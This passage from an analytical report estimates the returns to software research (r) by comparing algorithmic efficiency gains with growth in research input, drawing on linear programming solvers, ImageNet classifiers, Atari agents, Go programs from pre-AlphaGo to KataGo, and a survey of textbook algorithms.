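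The standstill could also mean that developers were working on something else. Practitioners had come to regard linear programming as solved, and Bixby estimates that slow linear programs are the bottleneck in only about 2% of mixed-integer programs. Gurobi's mixed-integer solver became 43 times faster between version 1.0 in 2009 and version 7.0, mostly during the standstill. If the same developers had shifted their effort to the harder mixed-integer problem, the research input for linear programming fell while the author count kept rising, and the ratio understates r.

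The author count is a poor guide to this effort because companies do much of the work. In 1987 and 1988, Bixby failed to get research funding for linear programming software, and then co-founded CPLEX. Companies rarely publish their best techniques, and Koch and colleagues could not say exactly which features each commercial solver had added. By contrast, *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) describes a release that had some public funding, and the paper has at least 20 authors. That paper can add more people to the count than a company with the same number of developers. The count also includes people who use linear programming to plan hospitals or railways without improving any solver. The direction of the bias in r depends on whether commercial teams grew faster or slower than the number of authors.

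Another complication is that a solver can use research from decades earlier. Bixby attributes a large jump in mixed-integer performance in 1998 to a "theoretical backlog" of academic ideas that commercial solvers had not yet adopted. Many were cutting planes, which are added constraints that exclude fractional answers but no whole-number ones. Ralph Gomory had published the first general method for generating them four decades earlier. Dividing the speedup of the late 1990s by the growth in authors during the same years therefore credits later researchers with this older work.

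### Solvers on graphics processors

As of 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used graphics processors. These chips are best at calculations on dense tables of numbers, but the tables in linear programs consist mostly of zeros. First-order methods suit graphics processors better than simplex does, because they rely on multiplications that the chip can split into many parts and carry out at once. Developers have since built first-order solvers for graphics processors.

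It is hard to say how much of the resulting speedup is due to software, because the answer can depend on the hardware used for the comparison. Suppose an interior-point solver takes 100 seconds on an ordinary processor and 80 on a graphics processor, while a new first-order solver takes 400 seconds on the ordinary processor and 10 on the graphics processor. Moving from the old solver on the ordinary processor to the new solver on the graphics processor saves 90% of the time. But the new solver is four times slower than the old one on the ordinary processor and eight times faster on the graphics processor.

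If this change took five years and the whole tenfold gain were attributed to software, efficiency would have grown by 46% a year. Dividing that by author growth of 7.3% gives a ratio above 6. A benchmark run only on ordinary processors would show no progress. The threshold of one assumes a fixed stock of computers, so the relevant gain is the gain on those computers. If they already have graphics processors, that gain is eightfold.

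If the graphics processor costs five times as much per second as an ordinary processor, the tenfold speedup only halves the cost. A fair test would also require both solvers to reach the same precision, because first-order methods can look much faster when a rough answer is good enough.

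## Image classification and game-playing agents: resources needed for a fixed score

Researchers can time old and new linear-programming solvers on the same problem, because a solver either finds the best solution or doesn't. An image classifier's accuracy, by contrast, rises with the computing power used to train it, so higher accuracy can come from better software, bigger computers or both. To isolate the effect of software, researchers hold the accuracy score fixed and record how much computation each new system needs to reach it.

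The usual test is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has about 1.28 million training pictures. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test pictures for which the classifier's first guess is right, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the right label is among its five best guesses.

### Matching AlexNet with less computation

AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, set off the wave of interest in deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI retrained AlexNet and a series of later networks and noted when each one first matched AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1%. They calculated the computation this took by multiplying the arithmetic operations per image by the number of images in the training set and the number of passes through it. The table shows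 the networks that set a new record for the least computation. The figures for EfficientNet came from its developers.

| Network | Year | Passes needed | Billions of operations per picture | Saving over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 times |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11 times |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21 times |
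| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25 times |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 times |

The computation needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months, or grew continuously at about 52% a year. Newer networks are not always more efficient by this measure. VGG-11, a 2014 network, is much more accurate than AlexNet when fully trained, but it needed 38% more computation to reach AlexNet's accuracy.

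The measured gain depends on how the networks are trained. Hernandez and Brown made the later networks' learning rates fall more smoothly during training, which hardly changed their final accuracy but often cut the computation needed to match AlexNet by a factor of two to four. A factor of four is two doublings, out of only five and a half in the whole record. AlexNet also trained for longer than it needed to. It had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have reduced the measured gain to 30-fold.

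Hernandez and Brown think 44-fold is probably an underestimate, because the count starts with AlexNet. Nobody knows how much computation the methods of 2011 would have needed to reach 79.1%, so the count leaves out the advance that AlexNet itself made. It also covers only the final training run. EfficientNet's design came partly from an automated search through many candidate networks, and the count omits the computation for that search. That computation is a research input, so leaving it out makes estimates of r too high.

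Counting money instead of operations would give a much faster rate of improvement. In a public contest, the cost of training a classifier to 92.9% top-5 accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, a 184-fold drop. The operations needed for that accuracy fell only 10-fold in four years. Newer chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of each chip contributed to the fall in cost, and most of that is not software efficiency in the sense of A.

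Efficiency improved more slowly in image classification than in the other tasks that Hernandez and Brown examined. The computation needed to match a 2014 system for translating English into French fell 61-fold in three years, which means efficiency doubled every six months.

### A statistical model of 124 classifiers

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used published results instead of retraining networks. They collected the reported accuracy of 124 classifiers, estimated how much computation each had used in training, and fitted an equation that predicts top-1 accuracy. Without its random noise, the equation is

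accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(computation)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(training pictures)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The amount of computation and the number of training images are multiples of what AlexNet used, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. Its predicted accuracy is 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%, close to the 63% it achieved.

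Each factor limits the score separately. Even with unlimited computation, which would bring σ(C) close to 1, the methods of 2012 would have reached only 86% using ImageNet's own training images.

The coefficient on the year in C measures how quickly software made better use of computation. Each year adds 0.159 to C, and getting the same increase from computation alone would take e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8, times as much of it. Efficiency therefore doubled about every eight months. Refitting the equation to resampled data gave an average doubling time of 8.95 months, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months. The yearly improvement in the use of data was too small to distinguish from zero.

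The equation assumes that software improves at a constant pace, so it gives a single average growth rate. Erdil and Besiroglu chose this assumption because most of their classifiers come from the later years, and they warn that the data can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down.

### Why the two rates differ

Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons for finding faster progress. The first is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, which early networks can reach with a modest amount of extra computation, so later software seems to save little. They support this with halving times for the computation needed to reach different top-1 accuracies. The last column of the table below divides the corresponding growth in efficiency by 64%, the annual growth in the number of authors, which is derived later.

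| Top-1 accuracy | Months for the computation needed to halve | Growth-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 | 1.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| 84% | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 88% | 0.7 | 19 |

The number in the last row is almost meaningless. In the fitted equation, the methods of 2012 could not have reached 88% with any amount of computation unless they had more pictures, so the measured saving becomes enormous. Between 60% and 84%, however, the halving time changes by less than a third. Hernandez and Brown also found that raising the target to the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger network from 2015, changed the halving time only from 16 months to 17. An easy target therefore seems to explain only a small part of the difference.

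The second reason is that retrained networks use modern software libraries, which run the same calculations faster on the same chips. An AlexNet retrained in 2019 benefits from these libraries, so the comparison leaves out their progress. But Hernandez and Brown counted operations, which a faster library does not reduce, so this explanation works mainly for classifiers whose computation Erdil and Besiroglu inferred from training time.

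The two measurements also use different networks. Erdil and Besiroglu excluded networks designed by automated search, which would rule out EfficientNet. But 16 months is well inside their interval, so the two measurements do not contradict each other.

Neither method fully separates software progress from adaptation to bigger computers, the problem that Christiano raised for chess. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a test in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave a small Vision Transformer, a modern type of network, only as much computation as a network from 1989 had used, and it did not perform well. Their method compares networks at the sizes developers chose, so it counts improvements that appear only at large scale as software progress.

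One study covers 2012 to 2019 and the other covers 2012 to 2022. Researchers have since applied Erdil and Besiroglu's approach to more than 200 language models.

### From a nine-month doubling to an r of 1.44

Erdil and colleagues used the nine-month doubling to estimate r. A doubling every nine months is continuous growth of about 92% a year, and their growth-rate ratio is 1.45, so the number of authors must have grown by about 64% a year in continuous terms. At that rate, it nearly doubled every year and rose almost 600-fold in a decade. The corresponding rates for SAT solving and linear programming were only 8.3% and 7.3%.

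The count of researchers grew so fast because it includes only people with papers labelled both "deep learning" and "computer vision", and few papers had both labels in 2012. Many of the people added later were probably already vision researchers, who switched to neural networks when these began to outperform other methods.

Updating the prior on the one growth rate gives a median r of 1.44, with a 50% range of 1.24 to 1.60 and a 90% range of 0.82 to 2.42. Under this estimate, the probability that r is below one is between 5% and 25%.

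Both growth rates behind that range are uncertain. The table below shows the growth-rate ratio for several efficiency doubling times and three rates of input growth. The first and last rows use the ends of Erdil and Besiroglu's interval. The lower input rates illustrate what a broader count might show.

| Efficiency doubles every | Input grows 64% a year | 40% a year | 25% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
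| 3.55 months | 3.7 | 5.9 | 9.4 |
| 9 months | 1.45 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| 16 months | 0.82 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 25.4 months | 0.51 | 0.82 | 1.3 |

With the published author count, the ratio is above one using the nine-month doubling time and below one using the 16-month one. The true ratio for the 16-month record may be even lower, because that record ends in 2019 and the author count probably grew fastest in the early years. Counting all computer-vision researchers instead would raise the ratio. If their number grew by 25% a year, the ratio would be near 4 with the nine-month doubling time and about 2 with the 16-month one.

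Neither count is clearly right. Vision researchers who worked on other methods in 2012 did little to reduce the compute needed to train neural networks, which is a reason to prefer the narrow count. But the narrow count also includes everyone who used a neural network to read medical scans or find faces in a crowd. If the number of such users grew faster than the number of people improving the networks, the relevant input grew by less than 64% a year and r is higher.

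Both counts leave out the computing power used for experiments. The computation used in the largest AI training runs of any kind doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. If the computation available for vision experiments grew even half as fast, it grew by about 122% a year, and r measured against it alone would be about 0.76.

### Falling research productivity with r above one

On these figures, efficiency in image classification grew at a steady 92% a year while the number of authors nearly doubled annually, so research productivity, measured as efficiency growth per author, fell by almost half every year. Research productivity for chip density fell much more slowly, by 6.8% a year. Yet r is above one in both cases, because efficiency grew faster than the number of researchers. If lambda is one, the vision figures give a beta of about 0.69, which means each doubling of efficiency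 cut research productivity by 38%.

Research productivity seems to fall even faster when measured by gains in accuracy per researcher than by gains in efficiency per researcher, for the same classifiers and researchers. By Erdil and Besiroglu's equation, a classifier with the same computation and training images as AlexNet would score 61% in 2012, 69% in 2015, 75% in 2018 and 80% in 2021. The gain shrinks from eight points in the first three years to about five in the last three, although software efficiency improves at a constant rate.

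### Atari games and data efficiency

For game-playing agents, the available record concerns data instead of computation. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) examined agents that learn to play 57 Atari video games by trial and error. The fixed score was that of DQN, a 2015 agent that trained on 200 million frames of each game, or 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second. Dorner used the training curves in later papers to find how many frames each new agent needed to match DQN's median score across the games, measured relative to human players.

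The number of frames needed to reach a fixed score halved about every 11 months. Progress was uneven, with almost none in 2016, and the most efficient agent in the record dates from 2018. Because Dorner relied on published curves, agents whose developers had not tried to save data may look less efficient than they could have been.

Erdil and colleagues divided this growth by the growth in the number of authors with papers labelled "reinforcement learning", about 46% a year. The ratio is 1.66, and the Bayesian median is 1.58 with a 90% range of 0.46 to 3.67. Choosing a different fixed score changes the result considerably. Dorner's doubling times range from 10 months for the score of an improved version of DQN to 18 months for that of a stronger agent called C51, which correspond to ratios of about 1.8 and 1.0. Progress was slower for the harder target, the reverse of the pattern in image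 classification. Dorner suspects that noise explains part of the slow result, because the record for C51's score changed only once in three years.

Data efficiency matters for robots that learn in the real world, where each trial takes time and can break something. It is a poor match for the threshold of one, which depends on how much computation the software saves. An agent can learn from fewer frames by reusing each frame for more rounds of training. Dorner reports that retuning one existing agent in this way cut the data it needed more than tenfold, and cites an increase of up to 32-fold in the computation per frame. An agent that needed a tenth of the frames but 32 times the computation on each would use 3.2 times as much computation in total. Its data efficiency would have risen by more than three doublings, but a fixed set of computers could train less than a third as many agents. According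 to Dorner, most of the improvements in the Atari record required much less extra computation than this, but the data don't include the amounts.

There is also a limit to how little data an agent can learn from. For one simulated walking task, the number of frames agents needed fell by half every five months, and Dorner calculates that at this pace an agent would learn to walk from a single frame within six and a half years. That is almost certainly impossible, so the returns to further research would have to fall soon on tasks like this one that agents already learn from little data.

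## Go: playing strength before and after AlphaGo

Records of Go programs' playing strength cover about four decades, but nobody seems to have published a value of r for Go. Erdil and colleagues estimated r for chess and four other fields, but not for Go. The closest work, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), estimates how much stronger Go programs become with more computing, not with more research. Any value of r for Go therefore requires an assumption about how fast the research input grew.

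### Stones, ranks and ratings

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround territory. After one move each, there are about 130,000 possible positions, compared with 400 in chess, so a program that tries every sequence of moves can't look as many moves ahead in the same time.

Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to about 7 dan. Each step is worth roughly one handicap stone, an extra stone the weaker player places on the board before the game. A 1-kyu player who gets three stones should have an even chance against a 3-dan player. The European Go Federation spaces these ranks 100 rating points apart, but a 100-point gap in its ratings does not always predict the same results as a 100-point Elo gap between programs.

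Programs get ratings by playing people on the KGS server or other programs on the Computer Go Server (CGOS). Each program runs on whatever computer its owner provides, so a rising rating can come from better software or a better machine.

### About one stone a year

Grace found that Go programs improved by about one stone a year over the three decades before 2013. The early evidence is thin. David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, warned that early programs rarely played in human tournaments and so had no proper ratings.

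In the Ing Cup, a computer Go competition that ran until 2000, each year's winner played strong teenage trainees with a handicap in the program's favour. The smallest handicap at which a program had won fell by a little under one stone a year on average, but the decline was uneven. It dropped from 17 stones to 13 in one year and later stayed the same for three years. On the KGS Go server, a version of the program Zen gained close to one rank a year from 2009 to 2013.

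In 2006, between those two records, programmers began using Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates a move by playing many games to the end, largely at random, and counting the wins. The program spends more of these games on moves that have done well so far, while occasionally trying the others, and gradually builds a tree of the most promising continuations. It doesn't need a hand-written rule for who is ahead, which had been very hard to write for Go. Programs soon reached 1 dan on a small 9 × 9 board.

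The strength of these programs depends on how many games they can play per move, so researchers could measure the value of extra computing. Grace reproduces a 2008 study on CGOS in which two programs, MoGo and the much weaker FatMan, gained around 100 Elo points per doubling of computing, with smaller gains at higher levels. A later experiment with the program Pachi showed the same decline, and Pachi gained even less when it ran on a cluster of separate machines.

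Grace did not measure hardware's share of the progress, but concluded that these gains were consistent with a share of around half. If a stone is worth 100 points and computers doubled in speed every two years, hardware would supply 50 of the 100 points gained each year. Software would supply the other 50, which is half a doubling of efficiency a year, or 35% continuous growth.

Thompson and colleagues instead converted the results of games between programs and people into ratings, and found that programs had gained an average of 84 points a year since the 1970s. The computing power that programs used had grown by about 95% a year since 1990. Across 104 programs, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 246 points, or 74 per doubling.

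Thompson and colleagues also report that computing power explains 49% of the variation in strength. This is close to Grace's half, but it measures how closely the programs' ratings follow their computing power. If the gain of 246 points per tenfold increase in computing power were due to computing alone, growth of 95% a year would supply about 71 of the 84 points gained each year, or 85%. But software improved over the same years and probably contributed some of the 246 points. When they instead compared the changes from one program to the next, the gain per tenfold increase fell to 209 points.

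The table below converts each version of the split into software growth and divides it by three assumed growth rates for research input.

| Basis for the split | Points a year from software | Software growth a year | Ratio if input grew 5% a year | 10% a year | 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of one stone (Grace) | 50 | 35% | 6.9 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Strength compared across programs (Thompson and colleagues) | 13 | 12% | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
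| Changes between successive programs (Thompson and colleagues) | 24 | 26% | 5.2 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

The last two rows mix periods, because the 84 points cover the years since the 1970s but the growth in computing starts in 1990. Both rows also include AlphaGo, so they are only a rough guide to the earlier period. The first row leaves out programmers who moved to bigger machines, such as MoGo's creators, who ran it on supercomputers in 2008.

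None of the three input rates comes from data. Grace names nine programs by individuals or pairs and five by university groups, but only as of around 2013, not year by year. Counting the programs that entered tournaments would include many that added no new ideas, and counting published researchers would miss hobbyists who never published. The table therefore shows only that r for this period was above one if research input grew by less than about 12% a year, and below one if it grew by more than about 35%.

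### AlphaGo: method, machines and staff

AlphaGo, which Google DeepMind announced in January 2016, kept Monte Carlo tree search and added two neural networks. A policy network suggests promising moves, so the search considers fewer moves. A value network estimates who is winning, so the program relies less on random games. DeepMind trained the networks on human games from the KGS Go server and then on games the program played against itself.

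AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games, though he won two of five faster informal games. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. In 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* dates the first Go program to 1968, 49 years before the Ke Jie match.

AlphaGo's strength surprised many people. In *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan called it a "nonlinear jump" and said he had expected Go to hold out until at least 2030. But in 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was only one year off.

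DeepMind reported that AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other programs, which corresponds to a lead of about 1,080 Elo points. Several things besides better software contributed to that lead. Brundage tried to separate them in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an essay from the day before the Lee Sedol match.

Hardware made a large difference to playing strength. The biggest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. Brundage could find no rival with more than about 36 ordinary processors, though Facebook's program used up to 64 graphics processors. The smallest version of AlphaGo, with 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, was only slightly stronger than the leading programs Crazy Stone and Zen.

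More hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000. The largest version had 40 times as many CPUs as the smallest (5.3 doublings) and 280 times as many GPUs (8.1 doublings). A gain of 800 points therefore works out to 100 to 150 points per doubling, similar to the gains of earlier programs.

Neural networks also made programs stronger. DeepMind reported that its networks, without any search, played about as well as the best tree-search programs of the time. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan on KGS in January 2016, reportedly because of neural networks. Facebook's program, which one or two people had built around neural networks, rose two or three ranks in a few months, whereas Go programs had been gaining about one rank a year.

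A comparison on equal hardware would show how much of AlphaGo's lead came from software, and Brundage suggested running Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster like AlphaGo's. Pachi's results suggest that the older programs would have gained less from a cluster than AlphaGo did. In that case, AlphaGo's software advantage would be small on one machine and large on a cluster. Christiano wanted to measure the same dependence on scale in chess.

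Staff numbers are a crude measure of research input. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo, while most rivals had one or two, an increase of 2.9 to 4.3 doublings. If AlphaGo's 1,080-point lead came entirely from software and each doubling of efficiency is worth 100 points, efficiency doubled about 11 times. If the fair comparison uses the version that ran on one graphics processor, efficiency hardly rose.

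The ratio of output to input therefore lies between roughly 0 and 3.7. This range treats one team's size as the input of the whole field and leaves out the computing DeepMind used for training and experiments. No public breakdown of DeepMind's spending shows how to weight that computing against staff.

### AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and KataGo

AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned only from games against itself. Thompson and colleagues give it a rating of 5,135, compared with about 3,800 for the strongest human. The gap is hard to interpret because the rating comes from games between programs.

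AlphaZero used a more general version of AlphaGo Zero's method and also learned chess and shogi. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown estimated that AlphaZero needed about 8 times less computation to reach AlphaGo Zero's strength. Its full training run used 4.4 times less computation than AlphaGo Zero's, and it matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps (4.4 × 700/390 ≈ 8). They put the two systems about a year apart, so the three doublings in efficiency took about four months each.

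That rate depends on which publication date one uses for AlphaZero. DeepMind first described AlphaZero in December 2017, less than two months after the AlphaGo Zero paper, and published the full paper a year later. If one uses the earlier date, efficiency doubled every two to three weeks. Hernandez and Brown caution that the result reflects one research group over a short time and should not be compared directly with their seven-year record for image classification. The result also measures training efficiency, to which the threshold of one applies only loosely.

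The growth-rate ratio is meaningless here because the available measure of research input is the number of authors per paper. DeepMind's papers on AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero list 20, 17 and 13 authors. From AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero, efficiency rose eightfold while the number of authors fell by almost a quarter, so the ratio is about minus 8.

Replacing yearly input with accumulated effort gives a positive r, but its value depends on when the effort began. Suppose lambda is one and the team stayed the same size. If the team had worked for one year before AlphaGo Zero, the next year doubled its accumulated effort, and r is 3. If it had worked for three years, the next year added only 0.42 doublings, and r is about 7. Neither starting point is defensible, because the team built on research by many people outside it.

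Open-source programs soon reduced the computation needed for training further. In 2019 David Wu, the developer of KataGo, reported that it needed about one-fiftieth as much computation as comparable methods. KataGo overtook the final version of ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, whereas ELF OpenGo had used thousands for two weeks.

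The fifty-fold gap in computation between ELF OpenGo and KataGo equals 5.6 doublings, but it is not a yearly rate. ELF OpenGo's developers wanted to reproduce AlphaZero, not to save computation, so part of the gap comes from reductions nobody had yet tried to make. Wu was the KataGo paper's only author, but he started from DeepMind's published method, so counting one developer would leave out nearly all the research KataGo depends on.

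These measurements date from 2016 to 2019. Volunteers have since donated computing to train stronger versions of KataGo, but there seems to be no comparable measurement of how much computation later Go programs save.

### How a jump distorts an average and a fit

When a field's methods change suddenly, its average growth rate depends on the dates a researcher chooses. Suppose a field's efficiency grows by 20% a year for 20 years, rises tenfold in the next year, and then goes back to growing by 20% a year, while research input grows by 10% a year throughout.

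| Period | Average growth in efficiency | Growth-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years before the jump | 20% | 2.0 |
| The same 20 years and the jump | 30% | 3.0 |
| Last five years, ending with the jump | 62% | 6.2 |
| All 20 years, the jump and ten years after it | 27% | 2.7 |

A researcher who becomes interested in a field because of a breakthrough is likely to choose something like the third row.

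Fitting the law of motion avoids this only if the noise model allows for jumps, as the one for chess did. Go has the further problem that staff and computing rose sharply at the same time as strength. A model that treats large jumps as nearly impossible would attribute the jump in strength to the extra input and give a high lambda, while one that allows them could attribute it to luck and give a low lambda. A single event is not enough to tell which model is right.

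The extra input was probably also a response to progress. Neural networks had already succeeded at recognising images and were starting to improve Go programs, which gave a company good reason to put a large team on the problem. If so, an estimate of lambda would be too high.

### Returns on research done elsewhere

Much of the research behind AlphaGo came from outside Go. Its networks treated the board as a 19 × 19 image and had the same basic design as the image classifiers of the time. AlphaGo Zero added residual connections, which also came from computer vision.

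A count of Go researchers leaves this work out, and the omission could be large. Hernandez and Brown guess that simply scaling up DQN, the Atari agent, to play Go could easily have needed 1,000 or more times as much computation as AlphaGo. That would be about ten doublings of efficiency that any record starting with AlphaGo misses.

The jump in playing strength looks like a very high return when measured against the number of Go programmers, partly because that count is low. Adding vision researchers doesn't produce a reliable figure either. The number of people publishing papers on deep learning and computer vision grew by about 64% a year, or 3.7 doublings between 2012 and 2016. Dividing AlphaGo's 0 to 11 doublings of software efficiency by 3.7 gives a ratio between 0 and about 2.9.

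It also counts work that improved image recognition, translation and much else as research on Go. But the jump did not come entirely from other fields. As Brundage points out, David Silver and Aja Huang of DeepMind knew both Go and Go programming well, and that knowledge shaped the networks and how DeepMind trained them.

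## Surveys of many algorithms and the bias in choosing domains

To calculate r, a researcher needs a task that stays the same for years, a record of how efficiently programs did it, and a measure of the effort spent improving them. Few kinds of software have all three. A spreadsheet program from 1990 and one from 2020 do different jobs, and nobody knows how many people worked on improving spreadsheets in between. The fields that have all three may not be typical, so their average r could be a poor estimate of the returns to software research in general.

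Economists who studied other industries had the same problem. In a passage that Erdil and colleagues quote, Bloom and colleagues explain that they chose cases mainly by whether they could get data on both the ideas a field produced and the research that went into them. They looked at many more cases than they published, and kept those they were most confident in. In their slides, they list the internal combustion engine, the speed of air travel and solar power among the cases they considered. Airliners have flown at about the same speed since the 1960s, so the air travel case would probably have shown returns close to zero.

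### How the requirements favour some fields

Requiring a long record favours fields that kept improving. Organisers tend to repeat a competition only while the results keep changing, so a problem solved perfectly in 1965 has no yearly contest. This selection raises the average r. Grace warns that the best-known problems may be those with unusually fast (or slow) progress. Grace also expects qualities that are easy to measure to improve faster than vaguer ones, especially when developers target the measure. For example, how well a program recognises speech in one setting is easier to measure than how many settings it works in.

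Having to count research input can lower estimates of r. Erdil and colleagues measure input by counting authors, which works only for subjects on which enough people publish, so their sample favours subjects that attracted many researchers. Image classification had the fastest efficiency growth of their fields, but its number of authors also grew so quickly that its estimated r was only 1.44.

Long records also tend to come from old fields. If the easiest improvements come first, a record that starts late leaves them out and gives a lower r than the field's whole history would. The Stockfish data, for example, begin in 2013, after decades of work on chess programs.

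Bloom and colleagues acknowledged that their case studies might not be representative, and checked them against Compustat, a database of company accounts. Research productivity fell in more than 85% of the firms, by about 10% a year on average, compared with 6.8% for computer chips and about 5% for crop yields. The check supports their claim that ideas are getting harder to find. It is weaker evidence about r, because r can be above one even while research productivity falls.

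### A survey of textbook algorithms

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, came closest to sampling algorithms without regard to how much they had improved. They chose one textbook per decade in each of 11 areas of computer science that leading universities teach, going back to the 1960s where such books existed. The 57 books contained 113 problems that the textbook writers thought important and that at least one research paper had addressed. Sherry and Thompson call each problem and all the methods for solving it an algorithm family. Sorting a list by comparing its items is one family, with 18 methods.

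They judged each method by how fast its number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n, in the worst case. The speedup is the number of steps the first method needs divided by the number the latest one needs, and the yearly improvement over t years is

yearly improvement = speedup^(1/t) − 1

They ignored years before 1940, since a method from ancient Greece would otherwise have an average improvement of almost zero.

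One family of algorithms finds the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest total, such as the run of days over which a shop made the largest net profit. Ulf Grenander posed this problem in 1977 with a method that tries every start and end and adds up the numbers between them, which takes about n³ steps. He soon found a method with n² steps, another researcher found one with about n × log(n), and in 1982 Kadane found one that reads through the list once, in about n steps. For a million numbers, the speedup from the first method to the last is a trillionfold, or 93% a year when spread over the 42 years from 1977 to 2019. For a thousand numbers, it is a millionfold, or 39% a year.

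All of this improvement came within five years. Any method must look at every number to find the best stretch, so the number of steps can't grow more slowly than it does in Kadane's algorithm. Further research on this measure would have an r of zero.

Most families progressed in a few big steps like these. Researchers made an average of only 1.44 improvements to each family after its first algorithm. The table below shows the results for the 110 families that Sherry and Thompson could rate. The last column divides the median by 7% a year, the growth in research input that Eth and Davidson assume in the estimate discussed below.

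| Size of problem | Median improvement a year | Families that improved faster than computer hardware | Ratio to 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand items | 6% | 18% | 0.9 |
| 1 million items | 15% | 30% | 2.1 |
| 1 billion items | 28% | 43% | 4.0 |

The same discoveries therefore put the typical family below the threshold of one or well above it, depending only on problem size.

### How the median can be 28% when nearly half stood still

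Just under half of the algorithm families showed little or no improvement, even on large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. In that 14%, the old method needed a number of steps that multiplied with each added item, and someone replaced it with a method whose number of steps grows much more slowly.

When the 110 families are ranked by speed of improvement, the median lies between the 55th and the 56th. Slightly fewer than half showed no improvement, so the median falls just past them, among the families that improved. Both findings are therefore true, but the 28% describes a family near the edge of the group that did not improve. If 50 of the 110 did not improve, adding 11 more such families would bring the median down to about zero.

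An earlier draft, Sherry and Thompson's *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, grouped the algorithms into 128 families instead of 113. The three medians were the same under both groupings, and in the draft 13% of families improved by more than 1,000% a year. But both versions use 57 textbooks chosen in the same way, so comparing them doesn't show how the results would change if the sample included problems that textbook writers ignore. Those writers may prefer problems with a clever improvement to teach, in which case the sample would overstate how fast algorithms improve.

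A family can be flat for several reasons. Its first algorithm may already have been as good as possible, and 19% of families began with methods that need at most about n × log(n) steps. Researchers may have neglected the problem, in which case its lack of progress isn't evidence about the returns to research. Or there may have been progress that Sherry and Thompson didn't count. They don't treat a change from one exponential method to another as an improvement, because huge problems remain out of reach either way. SAT solving would be flat by this rule, since every known method takes exponential time in the worst case, although solvers have become far faster on problems that arise in practice.

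They also leave out approximate methods and savings from using several processors. The survey excludes chess engines and image classifiers because nobody can verify that a chess move is the best one, and an image classifier's answer isn't guaranteed to be correct. The survey covers many problems with a narrow measure of progress, while the solver benchmarks measure practical speed on a few problems.

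Ignoring constant factors seems to have little effect on the estimated improvements. Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the full number of steps, including constants, for the first and last algorithms in 65% of families, and the improvements were nearly the same as without constants. Exceptions include some matrix multiplication methods that are faster in theory but have such large constants that people don't use them.

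### From 28% a year to an r of 4

Eth and Davidson used the survey to make a rough estimate of r for algorithms in general. They took the median improvement rate for problems with a billion items, 28% a year, because AI also uses very large datasets. To estimate growth in research input, they noted that between 1970 and 2014 the number of American programming jobs grew about 12-fold (about 5.8% a year), while bachelor's degrees in computer science grew 25-fold (7.6%) and master's degrees 20-fold (7.0%). Dividing 28% by roughly 7% gives an r of about 4, though they say readers should be especially skeptical of this estimate.

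The result ranges only from 3.7 to 4.8 across these three series. A bigger concern is that none of them may track research on the algorithms in the survey, since most programmers write software for businesses and never try to find a better sorting method. Still, the number of authors grew by 8.3% a year for SAT solving and 7.3% for linear programming, so 7% is a reasonable guess for an established, active field.

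Growth in the number of researchers is a worse guess for the growth of research effort on a single algorithm family than on the whole field. Computer scientists keep finding new problems, including 23 new families in the 1970s alone. If the number of researchers grows by 7% a year and the number of problems by 3%, effort per problem grows by only about 4%, and the ratio for the median family would be 7. Bloom and colleagues discuss the same argument for whole economies, where total research can grow while effort per product stays constant.

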